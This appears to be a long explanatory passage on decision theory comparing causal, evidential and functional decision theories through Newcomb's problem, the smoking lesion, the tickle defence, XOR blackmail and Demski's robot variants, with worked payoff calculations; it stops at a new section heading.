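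Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Two of these three thought their answers were consistent, and the third suspected that his weren't but stuck to them. Four friends are too few to generalise from, but some people evidently find it natural to combine the answers that Gibbard and Harper thought incompatible.

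Causal theorists reply to the test that binding oneself early causes the predictor to fill the box, while choosing later does not. An agent who values effects should care about this difference, so her two preferences don't conflict. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) accordingly divides the problem into two stages. Before the predictor gathers his information, the agent should commit to one-boxing. After that, the rational choice is to take both boxes.

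One might object that someone who had really committed herself would then take only one box. Schwarz accepts this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, but denies that she would be deciding anything at that point, because binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. He thinks a rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, although she could never rationally decide to do so on the spot.

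Yudkowsky responds by looking only at outcomes. People who committed to one box last week and people who choose one box on the spot both find the box full. A CDT agent objects that only the earlier decision caused the box to be full. But an EDT agent could similarly object that her early and late decisions about ice cream give her different evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks that if one excuse fails, so does the other. This is a good reply to someone who already judges decisions by the payoffs that go with them. A causal theorist doesn't, and she can consistently commit to one box in advance if possible and take both boxes if not. The test lets FDT distinguish the two problems, but it doesn't prove that one-boxing is rational.

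### The charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

People who take one box tend to leave rich, but James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied in 1999 that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrationality. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise the argument, refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, and one-boxing is irrational by analogy. On this view, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has made no mistake.

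Lewis (1981), in *Why Aincha Rich*, had made the same defence. He pointed out that there were no millions for the two-boxers to take when they chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Joyce turned this into a conversation between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type who refuses. But she says this is a wish to have Irene's options, and that given her own, she was right to take the money.

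Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad reasoning. For example, a predictor could pay only the people who choose an option because it comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions in general. Newcomb's predictor, however, responds only to the choice she foresees, regardless of the reasoning behind it, as Yudkowsky also argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Calling it irrational to take one box assumes an answer to the question the two sides are arguing about.

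If the wealth of one-boxers supports one-boxing, the long lives of people who refrain from smoking ought to support refraining. Yudkowsky answers this objection by restricting the comparison to problems he calls "decision-determined". In such a problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she chooses in decisions she actually faces, including choices that someone has predicted. Newcomb's problem qualifies, but the smoking lesion problem doesn't, because its outcome also depends on the lesion. Carriers who refrain die as often as carriers who smoke, so the smokers' death rate doesn't show that they reasoned badly. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, anyone who is going to take one box, for whatever reason, will probably find it full.

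Causal theorists can accept that comparisons must be fair and still reject this comparison. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters' better meals would be no evidence for CDT, and he concludes that winnings matter only when the agents face the same choice. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* includes a two-boxer, Chloe, who likewise objects that the one-boxers had different opportunities.

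Comparing Rachel's and Irene's winnings can't settle the argument, because causal theorists and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the two women faced the same choice. A causal theorist says they didn't, since Irene's box had a million dollars in it and Rachel's was empty. Yudkowsky thinks the choice was the same because the same rule connected each woman's choice with the contents of her box.

FDT also has to do well outside Newcomb's problem. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) argues that the money EDT agents make in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion in much the same way, as independent evidence that EDT is flawed. An FDT agent avoids that criticism because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion.

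Schwarz also has a counterexample, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in this new problem. People who would two-box in the ordinary problem get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box, including FDT agents, get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this problem is less fair than the original.

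Yudkowsky's definition rules out the demon example, because the demon's payment depends on a decision that the agent may never face. An FDT agent who knew she would face both problems with perfect predictors could take the demon into account. She would two-box in the ordinary problem, because that would bring her $1,002,000 across the two problems, while one-boxing would bring her $1,001,000. This weakens the example as an objection to FDT's method, but the example still counts against the claim that FDT agents always end up richer, because how often they do depends on which predictors they meet.

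### Which links may be cut

*Counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation of why the two problems feel different. It uses versions that are as alike as possible. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, no one without it does either, and the predictor is never wrong. The lesion lies outside the part of the brain that makes decisions and influences it through hormones. Each problem then has a common cause. The lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and the agent's brain causes both her choice and, through the predictor, the prediction. Yet people readily cut the link from the lesion to the choice by imagining that the agent could smoke or refrain with the same lesion, while they are much less willing to cut the link from her brain to her choice.

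Part of the proposed explanation is that the hormones could physically fail to arrive, which would contradict the story but not the laws of nature. It is harder to see how a person could make a different decision from the one their brain reached, unless someone added a device, such as a chip, that overrode the brain.

The other part concerns what readers will accept as the same problem. The predictor's role in Newcomb's problem is to predict, so readers would no longer recognise the problem if its guesses had nothing to do with the agent. The lesion both influences behaviour and causes cancer. Readers can remove its influence on behaviour and still feel that they are discussing the smoking lesion, because it still causes cancer.

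This plausibly describes how people imagine the two cases, but it doesn't justify treating them differently. A prediction could reach the box through a long chain of unreliable messengers and still depend on the agent's reasoning. A lesion could act directly on the agent's desires, without any hormones, and her cancer still wouldn't depend on what she concluded. Counting how many jobs the predictor or the lesion does is no better as a test. If Newcomb's predictor also sold tickets, she would still have that job after she stopped predicting, but without a prediction it would no longer be Newcomb's problem.

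The question also applies more to CDT than to FDT. A CDT agent cuts the link from the lesion to her choice when she intervenes on her act. The FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's model keeps that link. She imagines a different output from her decision function, while the lesion still determines which function she runs. If every carrier smokes, a carrier who imagines refraining has to imagine an exception to that rule. But the rule holds among FDT agents only because the carrier's function returns "smoke", so she should expect it to fail if the function returned something else.

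An agent who follows functional decision theory cares how the common cause leads to the million dollars. In Newcomb's problem, her brain affects the contents of box B only through the conclusion that her reasoning will reach, which the predictor is trying to work out. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes cancer whatever she concludes.

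## Can an evidential decision theorist smoke as well?

Almost everyone, including evidential theorists, thinks the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) quotes Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, as saying that she should smoke, and adds that as far as he knows everyone agrees. Evidential theorists therefore need to find a mistake in the calculation that led the EDT agent to refrain. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells proposed that the agent's mistake is leaving out something she knows about herself.

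### The tickle defence

According to the tickle defence, an evidential decision theorist can smoke as well. The lesion causes smoking by making people want to smoke. Someone who wants a cigarette can normally tell that she does, and this craving, or "tickle", is already evidence that she has the lesion. If she takes it into account before she decides, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.

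Suppose that in the earlier population of 2,000, half of whom have the lesion, 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers feel a desire to smoke. Suppose also that 70% of the people who feel the desire smoke, compared with 30% of those who don't, and that the lesion has no other effect on who smokes. (The price of cigarettes and the company people keep might explain why desire and smoking don't match exactly.) These made-up figures give the same totals as before, 600 smokers with the lesion and 400 without it.

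| | Smokers with the lesion | Refrainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel the desire | 525 of 700 (75%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
| People who don't | 75 of 300 (25%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| Everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Smoking is evidence of the lesion only in the bottom row. The desire to smoke "screens off" the act from the lesion, so once the agent knows about the desire, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

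An agent who feels the desire has a 75% chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or refrains. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.255 in both cases.

Refrain: 0.255 × $1,000,000 = $255,000

Smoke: 0.255 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $256,000

So she smokes, although she follows EDT. Without the information about her desire, she would have valued smoking at $403,000 and refraining at $598,000. A CDT agent who knows her desire gets the same totals as she does, $256,000 for smoking and $255,000 for refraining, because she holds the chance of the lesion at 75% whether or not she smokes. An FDT agent gets them too, because her desire tells her which decision function she is running, and the lesion doesn't depend on that function's output. In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, only carriers enjoy smoking, so an agent who could read her own values would know that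 she had the lesion. Under all three theories, smoking would then be worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000.

Eells did not need a literal itch. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, his agent believes that a common cause can affect her acts only through her beliefs and desires, so it is enough for her to know what those are. (A lesion that worked through her decision rule would be another matter.)

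The defence requires the agent to be almost certain about her own desires. In the population above, an EDT agent who is 99% sure that she feels the desire still thinks the lesion is about 0.9 percentage points more likely if she smokes. That difference lowers her expected value from smoking by roughly $9,200, so she refrains. If she is 99.9% sure, the reduction is only about $930, and she smokes.

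Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed a different remedy in 1983, called ratification. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. Suppose that she decides to smoke if and only if she has the lesion, and that failing to carry out her decision would give no further evidence about the lesion. If she has decided to refrain, she values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $991,000. If she has decided to smoke, she values refraining at $10,000 and smoking at $11,000. Smoking looks better in both cases, so only smoking is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, distrust the test partly because in some problems no act passes it.

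Both remedies have a drawback in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can already infer the prediction from her beliefs and desires, her act is no longer evidence about box B, and she takes both boxes. An EDT agent who uses the tickle defence therefore smokes and two-boxes, as a CDT agent does. Gibbard and Harper allowed this combination as one of two, but two-boxing loses her the million that made EDT attractive. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem.

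Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people see at once that smoking can't hurt the agent, and that evidential theorists then look for a way to say so without mentioning causes. He also reports Ahmed's reply that an agent who can sense whether she has the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, because a real one would show which theory is correct, and here the theories agree.

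Ahmed's reply is right as a point about test cases, but it concedes a lot to Eells. In the usual story the agent loves smoking, and people who love smoking generally know it. The theories disagree only if we add that she can't tell what she wants, which makes a simple story strange.

### A population without smokers

If EDT agents can't observe their own desires, the statistics they rely on have a problem. Imagine 1,000 such agents, 200 of them with the lesion. If they all accept the standard calculation, they all refrain from smoking, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion in this group.

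Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the EDT agent's probabilities are wrong for agents like her. The probabilities could be accurate only if she lived among people who make decisions differently. She would also have to be unaware of both that difference and her own desires.

CDT and FDT agents don't have this difficulty. In the model with two utility functions, carriers who follow FDT smoke and non-carriers refrain. CDT agents do the same, because a CDT agent smokes whenever she values smoking above zero.

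| Rule that everyone follows | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Deaths from cancer | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0 | None | 206 | $794,000 |
| CDT | 200 | 200 | 206 | $794,200 |
| FDT | 200 | 200 | 206 | $794,200 |

A CDT or FDT agent can therefore go on smoking while correctly believing that every smoker of her kind has the lesion. The EDT agent gives up smoking because of a correlation that doesn't exist among people who reason as she does.

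An evidential decision theorist can't fix this just by correcting her beliefs, because whether EDT agents believe that smoking is evidence of the lesion or that it isn't, the belief becomes false when they all act on it. Suppose a few EDT agents smoke by accident, carriers and non-carriers at the same rate. Smoking is then no evidence of the lesion. But once EDT agents learn this, the carriers will start smoking for pleasure and the non-carriers won't. Smoking becomes strong evidence of the lesion again, which gives them all a reason to stop, and once they do, only the accidental smokers are left and smoking is no longer evidence.

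An evidential theorist could answer that the statistics come from the general public, most of whom have never heard of decision theory and smoke if they feel like it. The correlation would then be real, but the agent would have a reason to doubt that it applies to her, because she is deciding differently from the people surveyed.

Even accurate beliefs wouldn't solve every problem of this kind for EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an EDT agent knows that she almost always takes the $1, she treats taking the $100 as nearly certain evidence of a cosmic ray and expects to end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, and her beliefs about herself remain true. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

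### Giving up on the smoking lesion

Eells objected in 1984 that the smoking lesion problem looks contrived when written out in full, because the agents must choose without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They also grant that EDT can handle the problem with a tickle defence.

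This is a large concession, because they had used the problem as evidence against EDT and now need a different argument against it. It doesn't affect their derivation of FDT's verdict, which didn't rely on EDT getting the problem wrong.

Murder Lesion, the earlier story of the despot and the brain lesion, also has problems. Andy Egan published it in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT, and critics have also used it against FDT. In the version Levinstein and Soares discuss, one person in five has the lesion, which makes people bolder but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten carriers shoot, and they always miss, which makes the despot crueller. One in ten non-carriers shoots, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0.

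Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an EDT agent values shooting at about −16.7 and doesn't shoot. A CDT agent starts from the 20% base rate and gets 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which favours shooting. But her inclination to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion, and once she thinks this 25% likely, she values shooting at exactly 0. On the version of CDT that Levinstein and Soares criticise, she ends up indifferent at this point and sometimes shoots. If the correlation were nearly perfect, she would shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5, when she could have had 0 by never shooting.

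The story doesn't settle what an FDT agent should do, because it doesn't say how the lesion influences shooting without changing the output of the FDT function. Levinstein and Soares suppose that everyone has one of two kinds of wiring. Regardless of what FDT recommends, one kind sometimes makes people shoot and the other sometimes stops them from shooting. The lesion makes the first kind more common. FDT's recommendation affects only people whose wiring doesn't override it, and 20% of them have the lesion, the same as in the whole population. Shooting is worth 2 on average for them, so FDT recommends it.

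Suppose that 90% of carriers have the first kind of wiring, 90% of non-carriers have the second, and both kinds override FDT 90% of the time. The average result across the population is −3.94 if FDT recommends shooting and −4.14 if it recommends holding fire. So recommending shooting helps, even though the people who shoot average about −11.8. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse than abstainers, and attribute this to factors that no recommendation could change.

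They are right about the arithmetic, but they chose a version of the problem in which the lesion is no more common among people who follow FDT than among everyone else. They acknowledge that other ways of filling in the details may have other correct answers. The case is therefore weak evidence either for or against FDT.

### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares replace the smoking lesion with a case called XOR blackmail, and give two reasons: its agent doesn't have to be unsure of her own desires, and the tickle defence doesn't work in it. Soares and Benya Fallenstein published the case in 2015. ("XOR" is a term from logic for "exactly one of the two".)

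An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The letter truthfully states that the predictor sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter. If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities:

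| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She is someone who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter conditions on each act. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. Anyone who can predict her reliably can therefore take $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites.

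Paying has no effect on whether a house has termites. Suppose 100 of 10,000 houses are infested. If all the owners are payers, the predictor writes to the 9,900 with sound houses and collects $9.9 million, and the other 100 lose $1,000,000 each. If all the owners are refusers, it writes to the owners of the same 100 infested houses, and nobody pays. Payers who get the letter lose much less than refusers who get it, but only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are sound and to refusers when their houses are infested.

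Knowing her own desires doesn't help the EDT agent here. In the smoking lesion table, once the desire was known, smokers and refrainers had the same chance of having the lesion. But once she has the letter, no desire she could know about makes termites equally likely whether she pays or refuses. Even if she knows everything about what she wants and is nearly certain that she will pay, she can't receive the letter, refuse, and have a house without termites. Conditioning on refusal therefore still raises the probability of termites to 1.

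Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification fails too, since she pays even if she knows she is going to pay. They add that the only way to stop her is to make her certain that she will refuse, so that she can't condition on paying. They endorse James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it works only when someone else has already identified the right act and persuaded the agent that she will choose it.

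The argument relies on a predictor who foresees the act itself, including any slips. If the predictor went only by the agent's settled intentions, an agent who knew those intentions would also know the prediction. If she knew she intended to pay, receiving the letter would mean her house was sound whatever she did next, so she could keep her $1,000. The tickle defence is harder to apply to an earlier blackmail case from Benya Fallenstein, in which the agent follows a "chicken rule": if it can prove which action it will take, it does something else. It therefore can't work out in advance that it will pay, but it still knows that the prediction will be correct, and it apparently pays. The tickle defence fails in this case, but only for a very unusual agent.

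An FDT agent refuses to pay, because when she imagines her function returning "pay", she imagines a change in when the letter arrives but not in whether she has termites. Suppose she thought the rumour had a 1% chance of being true. Being a payer would cost her 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and being a refuser would cost her $10,000. Levinstein and Soares also charge the payer $1,000 in the termite case, which makes the difference $1,000 instead of $990. With a perfect predictor, a payer with termites wouldn't get a letter, but refusing costs less on either calculation.

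A CDT agent also refuses to pay, because her act can't cause or cure an infestation. To show how her reasoning differs from an FDT agent's, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that each agent refuses, finds termites, and then considers what would have happened if she had paid. The FDT agent would say that the letter would never have come. The CDT agent would say that it would have come anyway, even though this would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake, and that she would have had the termites and lost another $1,000.

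Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail counts against EDT but would prefer a case without such an exotic predictor. In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture a man named John. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is red 90% of the time if he faces torture and 10% of the time if he doesn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He knows he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

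An EDT agent in John's position pays. Isaacs and Levinstein fully work out a version in which the lights also differ in brightness, so that no two moments look alike. In that version, his probability of torture on seeing red is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Paying makes red lights more common and so weaker evidence of torture, but the coin has already landed. The correlation depends on whether he pays, so knowing his desires doesn't remove it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict.

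### How an evidential theorist can refuse to pay

One evidential reply, from Treutlein's (2017) *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, is that if the predictor simulates the agent, an agent reading the letter can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. The letter then gives her less information about whether the real house has termites, because a simulated agent reads it either way.

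Whether this is enough to stop her paying depends on how she assigns probabilities to where she is. Suppose there is one simulation and a 1% chance of termites. If she pays, an agent reads the letter once if there are termites (in the simulation) and twice if there aren't. If she refuses, an agent reads it twice if there are termites and once if there aren't. Counting every reading equally, her probability of termites is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. That difference is worth nearly $15,000, so she still pays. She refuses if she reasons that someone was bound to read the letter at least once, so reading it is no evidence about termites. But this reasoning applies a principle about evidence that, according to Isaacs and Levinstein, most people in the field reject. With many simulations, she would have less reason to pay, because one extra reading would make little difference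 to her probability of termites.

A more thorough reply is to make EDT "updateless". An updateless agent judges policies, meaning plans for what to do after each possible observation, by the probabilities she had before observing anything. Before any letter arrives, learning that she is someone who pays would be worse news than learning that she is someone who refuses, because her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses. She adopts the policy of refusing and keeps to it when the letter comes. She also refuses to pay in John's cell, because neither policy is evidence about the coin.

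An ordinary EDT agent would agree with the updateless one if she could bind herself in advance, just as she would have bound herself to choosing vanilla ice cream before drinking Newcomb's soda. But she changes her mind when the letter arrives. Being updateless removes this conflict, though the agent must then keep to her policy even after learning something that makes another act look better. In some problems that means turning down money she can see. FDT agents accept the same drawback, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent also chooses among policies in the version of FDT they prefer.

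The updateless agent can smoke too. In the population of 2,000, half the people have the lesion and half feel the desire. If the lesion affects who feels the desire but not which policy anyone adopts, then no policy is evidence of the lesion. Never smoking is worth $500,000. Smoking if she feels the desire is worth $500,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, so she adopts that policy. She also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because a policy of one-boxing is good evidence that the predictor has filled box B. An updateless EDT agent who can tell what she wants therefore makes the same choice as an FDT agent in all three problems.

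## What happens when the agent does not know what she wants?

An updateless EDT agent can smoke if she can tell that she wants to. Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) considers an agent who can't tell. (A "steelman" is the strongest form of an argument.) Demski suspected that EDT could handle every standard case against it, including XOR blackmail, if the agent chose her policy early enough. He wanted to know whether any case still called for causal reasoning. He had to revise the original smoking lesion problem to test this, because if EDT agents all refuse to smoke, there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

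### Robots that can't see their own desires

Demski imagines equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because they have to pay for something to smoke. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they haven't seen the list, and no robot knows its own type.

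| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| A smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| A smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Another robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Another robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover and no other robots, so half of these outcomes never happen. A robot that doesn't know its type still has to assign values to that half.

In Demski's design, a robot can value smoking at +10 without knowing that it does. One part of the robot holds its beliefs about the world, which include nothing about its own utility function. Another part combines those beliefs with the utility function to calculate the best act. The first part has no access to this calculation, so the robot can't use the tickle defence. Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he thinks it is a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their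 own values.

Neal finds that Newcomb's problem requires similar ignorance if the predictor predicts by sorting people into categories. If someone knows her category and how often the predictor expects people in it to take one box, her choice gives her no evidence about box B. Neal thinks it implausible that people would be ignorant of a category based on age or height, but quite plausible if it depends on gene variants. People usually know more about their desires than about their genes, so Demski has to build in the agent's ignorance of her desires.

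### Why evidential robots hardly ever smoke

Suppose every robot occasionally smokes by accident, so that neither act has probability zero. Robots that dislike smoking do it only by accident. The smoke-lovers are as unsettled as the EDT agents with the lesion were. If none of them chose to smoke, smoking would be worth −40 to them and refraining −50, but if they all chose to, smoking would be worth about −90 and refraining about 0.

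EDT smoke-lovers therefore settle at a rate of smoking that makes them indifferent between the two acts. Demski describes this equilibrium in words, and a commenter on the post worked out formulas for any mix of robots. For equal numbers, let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others. A smoker is then a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1). Because hardly any robots smoke, refraining is almost no evidence, and a refrainer's probability of being a smoke-lover stays at about 0.5. The two acts are equally good for a smoke-lover when

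−100 × k/(k + 1) + 10 = −100 × 0.5

so k/(k + 1) is 0.6 and k is 1.5. If the accident rate is 1% and there are 1,000 robots of each type, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 other robots smoke. Both acts are worth −50 to a smoke-lover. A robot of the other type values smoking at −61 and refraining at −50, so it has no wish to join in.

In general, an EDT smoke-lover will smoke only if smoking raises its probability of destruction by no more than ten percentage points, because destruction lowers its utility ten times as much as smoking raises it. If over 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers, even proof that a robot is a smoke-lover raises that probability by less than ten points, and smoking becomes common. For example, if 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke.

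The repair answers the complaint that the original problem gives an EDT agent false statistics. These robots have accurate beliefs about a population of robots that reason as they do, and they still make the wrong choice. In the example, the hunter destroys all 1,000 smoke-lovers, including 985 that gave up a pleasure worth 10 and gained nothing by it.

Choosing a policy early doesn't help, because a newly built robot already doesn't know its type. One commenter suggested that the robots could adopt a program that looks up their true utility function and then follows CDT. Demski replied that robots that dislike smoking would reject the program. Such a robot doesn't know that it dislikes smoking, so it thinks the program might make it smoke, and it counts that as a loss.

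### Causal and functional robots

A CDT smoke-lover holds its probability of being a smoke-lover at 0.5 whichever act it considers.

Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

Refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

It smokes, and Demski thinks it is right to. He doesn't calculate what an FDT robot would do, but Yudkowsky and Soares's model with two decision functions also works here with different numbers. Smoke-lovers run one function and the other robots run another. A smoke-lover doesn't know which kind of robot it is, so when it imagines its function returning "smoke", it considers two cases. If it is a smoke-lover, it smokes and the hunter destroys it, which is worth −90. If it isn't, the other function determines what it does and returns "refrain", which is worth 0.

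Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45

Refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

So the FDT smoke-lover smokes too. Its margin is 5 instead of 10, because it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the function it is calculating controls what it does.

### Payoffs that turn the case against CDT

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs. The robots no longer care whether they live or die. Smoking gives a smoke-lover a pleasure worth 10, followed by a sickness worth −100 unless the hunter destroys the robot first. The other robots value smoking at −100 regardless. Refraining is worth 0 to every robot, and the hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers and no others.

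A smoke-lover in this story ought to smoke, because it will get the pleasure and the hunter will destroy it before it gets sick. But a CDT smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being spared, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that robots of the other type would never choose to smoke, whatever they believed. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it, so it values smoking at about +10 and smokes.

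In the two-function model, FDT recommends the same act as EDT but arrives at a different total. If the robot is a smoke-lover, it gets 10 when its function returns "smoke". If it isn't, the other function still returns "refrain", which is worth 0.

Smoke: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5

Refrain: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

| Rule the smoke-lover follows | Demski's payoffs: smoke / refrain | Treutlein's payoffs: smoke / refrain |
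|---|---|---|
| EDT | −50 / −50 | +10 / 0 |
| CDT | −40 / −50 | −40 / 0 |
| FDT | −45 / −50 | +5 / 0 |

FDT and CDT usually differ when something other than the agent's own act depends on her function's output, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Here nothing else depends on it, and the theories differ because the robot isn't sure that the function it is calculating controls its act. The CDT robot intervenes on the act itself, so it has to consider that it might be a robot of the other type that smokes and then falls sick, even though no robot of that type would choose to smoke. The FDT robot imagines a change only in the smoke-lovers' function, which makes no difference to what it does if it isn't a smoke-lover. With Demski's payoffs, this halves the margin in favour of smoking, but with Treutlein's it removes the −90 from the sum, so the FDT robot smokes and the CDT robot doesn't.

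The FDT robot doesn't treat smoking as evidence about its type, so it still gives each type a probability of 50%. But it needs to hold the other function's output fixed, and Schwarz has questioned whether an FDT agent may do that. If the two outputs had to change together, imagining "smoke" would mean imagining robots of both types smoking. The total would then drop to −40, and the FDT robot would refrain, like the CDT robot. In the original smoking lesion problem, and with Demski's payoffs, linking the outputs changes the margin but not the choice. FDT's answer to Treutlein's version is therefore less secure than its answer to Demski's.

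### Probability and utility from different knowledge

Treutlein thinks the trouble comes from an inconsistency in the robots' expected utility formula, not from EDT's inability to take account of everything that goes into its decision, as Demski had suggested. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to not being a smoke-lover, but multiplies that probability by a smoke-lover's utility. It is therefore using its utility function in the same calculation that treats the function as unknown. This is how an EDT robot's act can give it what Treutlein calls "back-handed" information about what it wants.

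A robot that was consistently ignorant would value each possibility with the utility function it would have if that possibility were true. With Demski's payoffs, the calculation would be:

Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

Refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Every robot would do this calculation and smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot would refrain instead. Treutlein concludes that no problem like Newcomb's arises for agents who calculate this way.

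The complaint is fair, but consistency leaves some agents worse off. With Demski's payoffs, robots that dislike smoking now smoke, and with Treutlein's, smoke-lovers miss a pleasure worth 10. Sjölander describes a similar problem. He defines EDT and CDT as rules for maximising an average over a population, so agents with correct beliefs all do the same thing, even if it suits only some of them. He proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises her own expected utility. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people, refraining suits the rest, and each person gets 1 from the act that suits her and 0 from the other. If they all follow CDT, they all smoke and average 0.6. If they all follow personal decision theory, they average 1. But Sjölander's proof that his rule does best assumes that each agent correctly predicts her own utility from each act, and a robot that could do that would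 know its type.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have the carrier value every possibility as a smoker would, including the possibility that she has no lesion. Correcting this would change the value she assigns to smoking without the lesion from $1,000 to −$1. Her totals for smoking and refraining would change by the same amount, because her function doesn't control her act if she has no lesion. Smoking would still come out ahead by p × $1,000, where p is her probability of having the lesion, so she would still smoke.

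The complaint is a more serious problem for the set-up. Carriers and non-carriers have different decision functions only because each agent's real desires enter her calculation but not her beliefs. If her desires entered neither, they would all calculate the same function. With p at 0.2, smoking would be worth 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $1 = $199.20 more than refraining, so they would all smoke. FDT would still advise carriers to smoke and would now advise non-carriers to smoke too. But smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion, so an EDT agent with accurate beliefs would also smoke.

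### The magic sword

Another commenter thought CDT was right to refrain in Treutlein's version, and retold it to show why. The people of a kingdom are either good or evil, and they can't tell which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which she values at 10, and afflicts an evil person with lifelong itching, which she values at -100. Evil people see no value in heroism. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0. The payoffs are the same as Treutlein's except for one, which the commenter thought Treutlein had got wrong.

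Someone who believes most people are evil would seem foolish to pick up the sword, and CDT recommends leaving it. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good. The commenter grants that this inference would be sound, but points out that it uses information the problem doesn't supply.

The story is persuasive, probably because readers picture a person who would reason the same way whether she was good or evil. The consistent calculation suits her. At even odds, it gives taking the sword a value of −45, so she should leave it. The robots, however, each reason from their own values. The sword is worth at most 0 to an evil robot, so its reasoning could never end in "take it". A good robot can work this out from the description of the problem, without any warm feeling. The story is a good argument for caution in agents who can't learn their values even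 from their own reasoning, but it doesn't defend CDT for robots built to Demski's design.

### Demski's second thoughts

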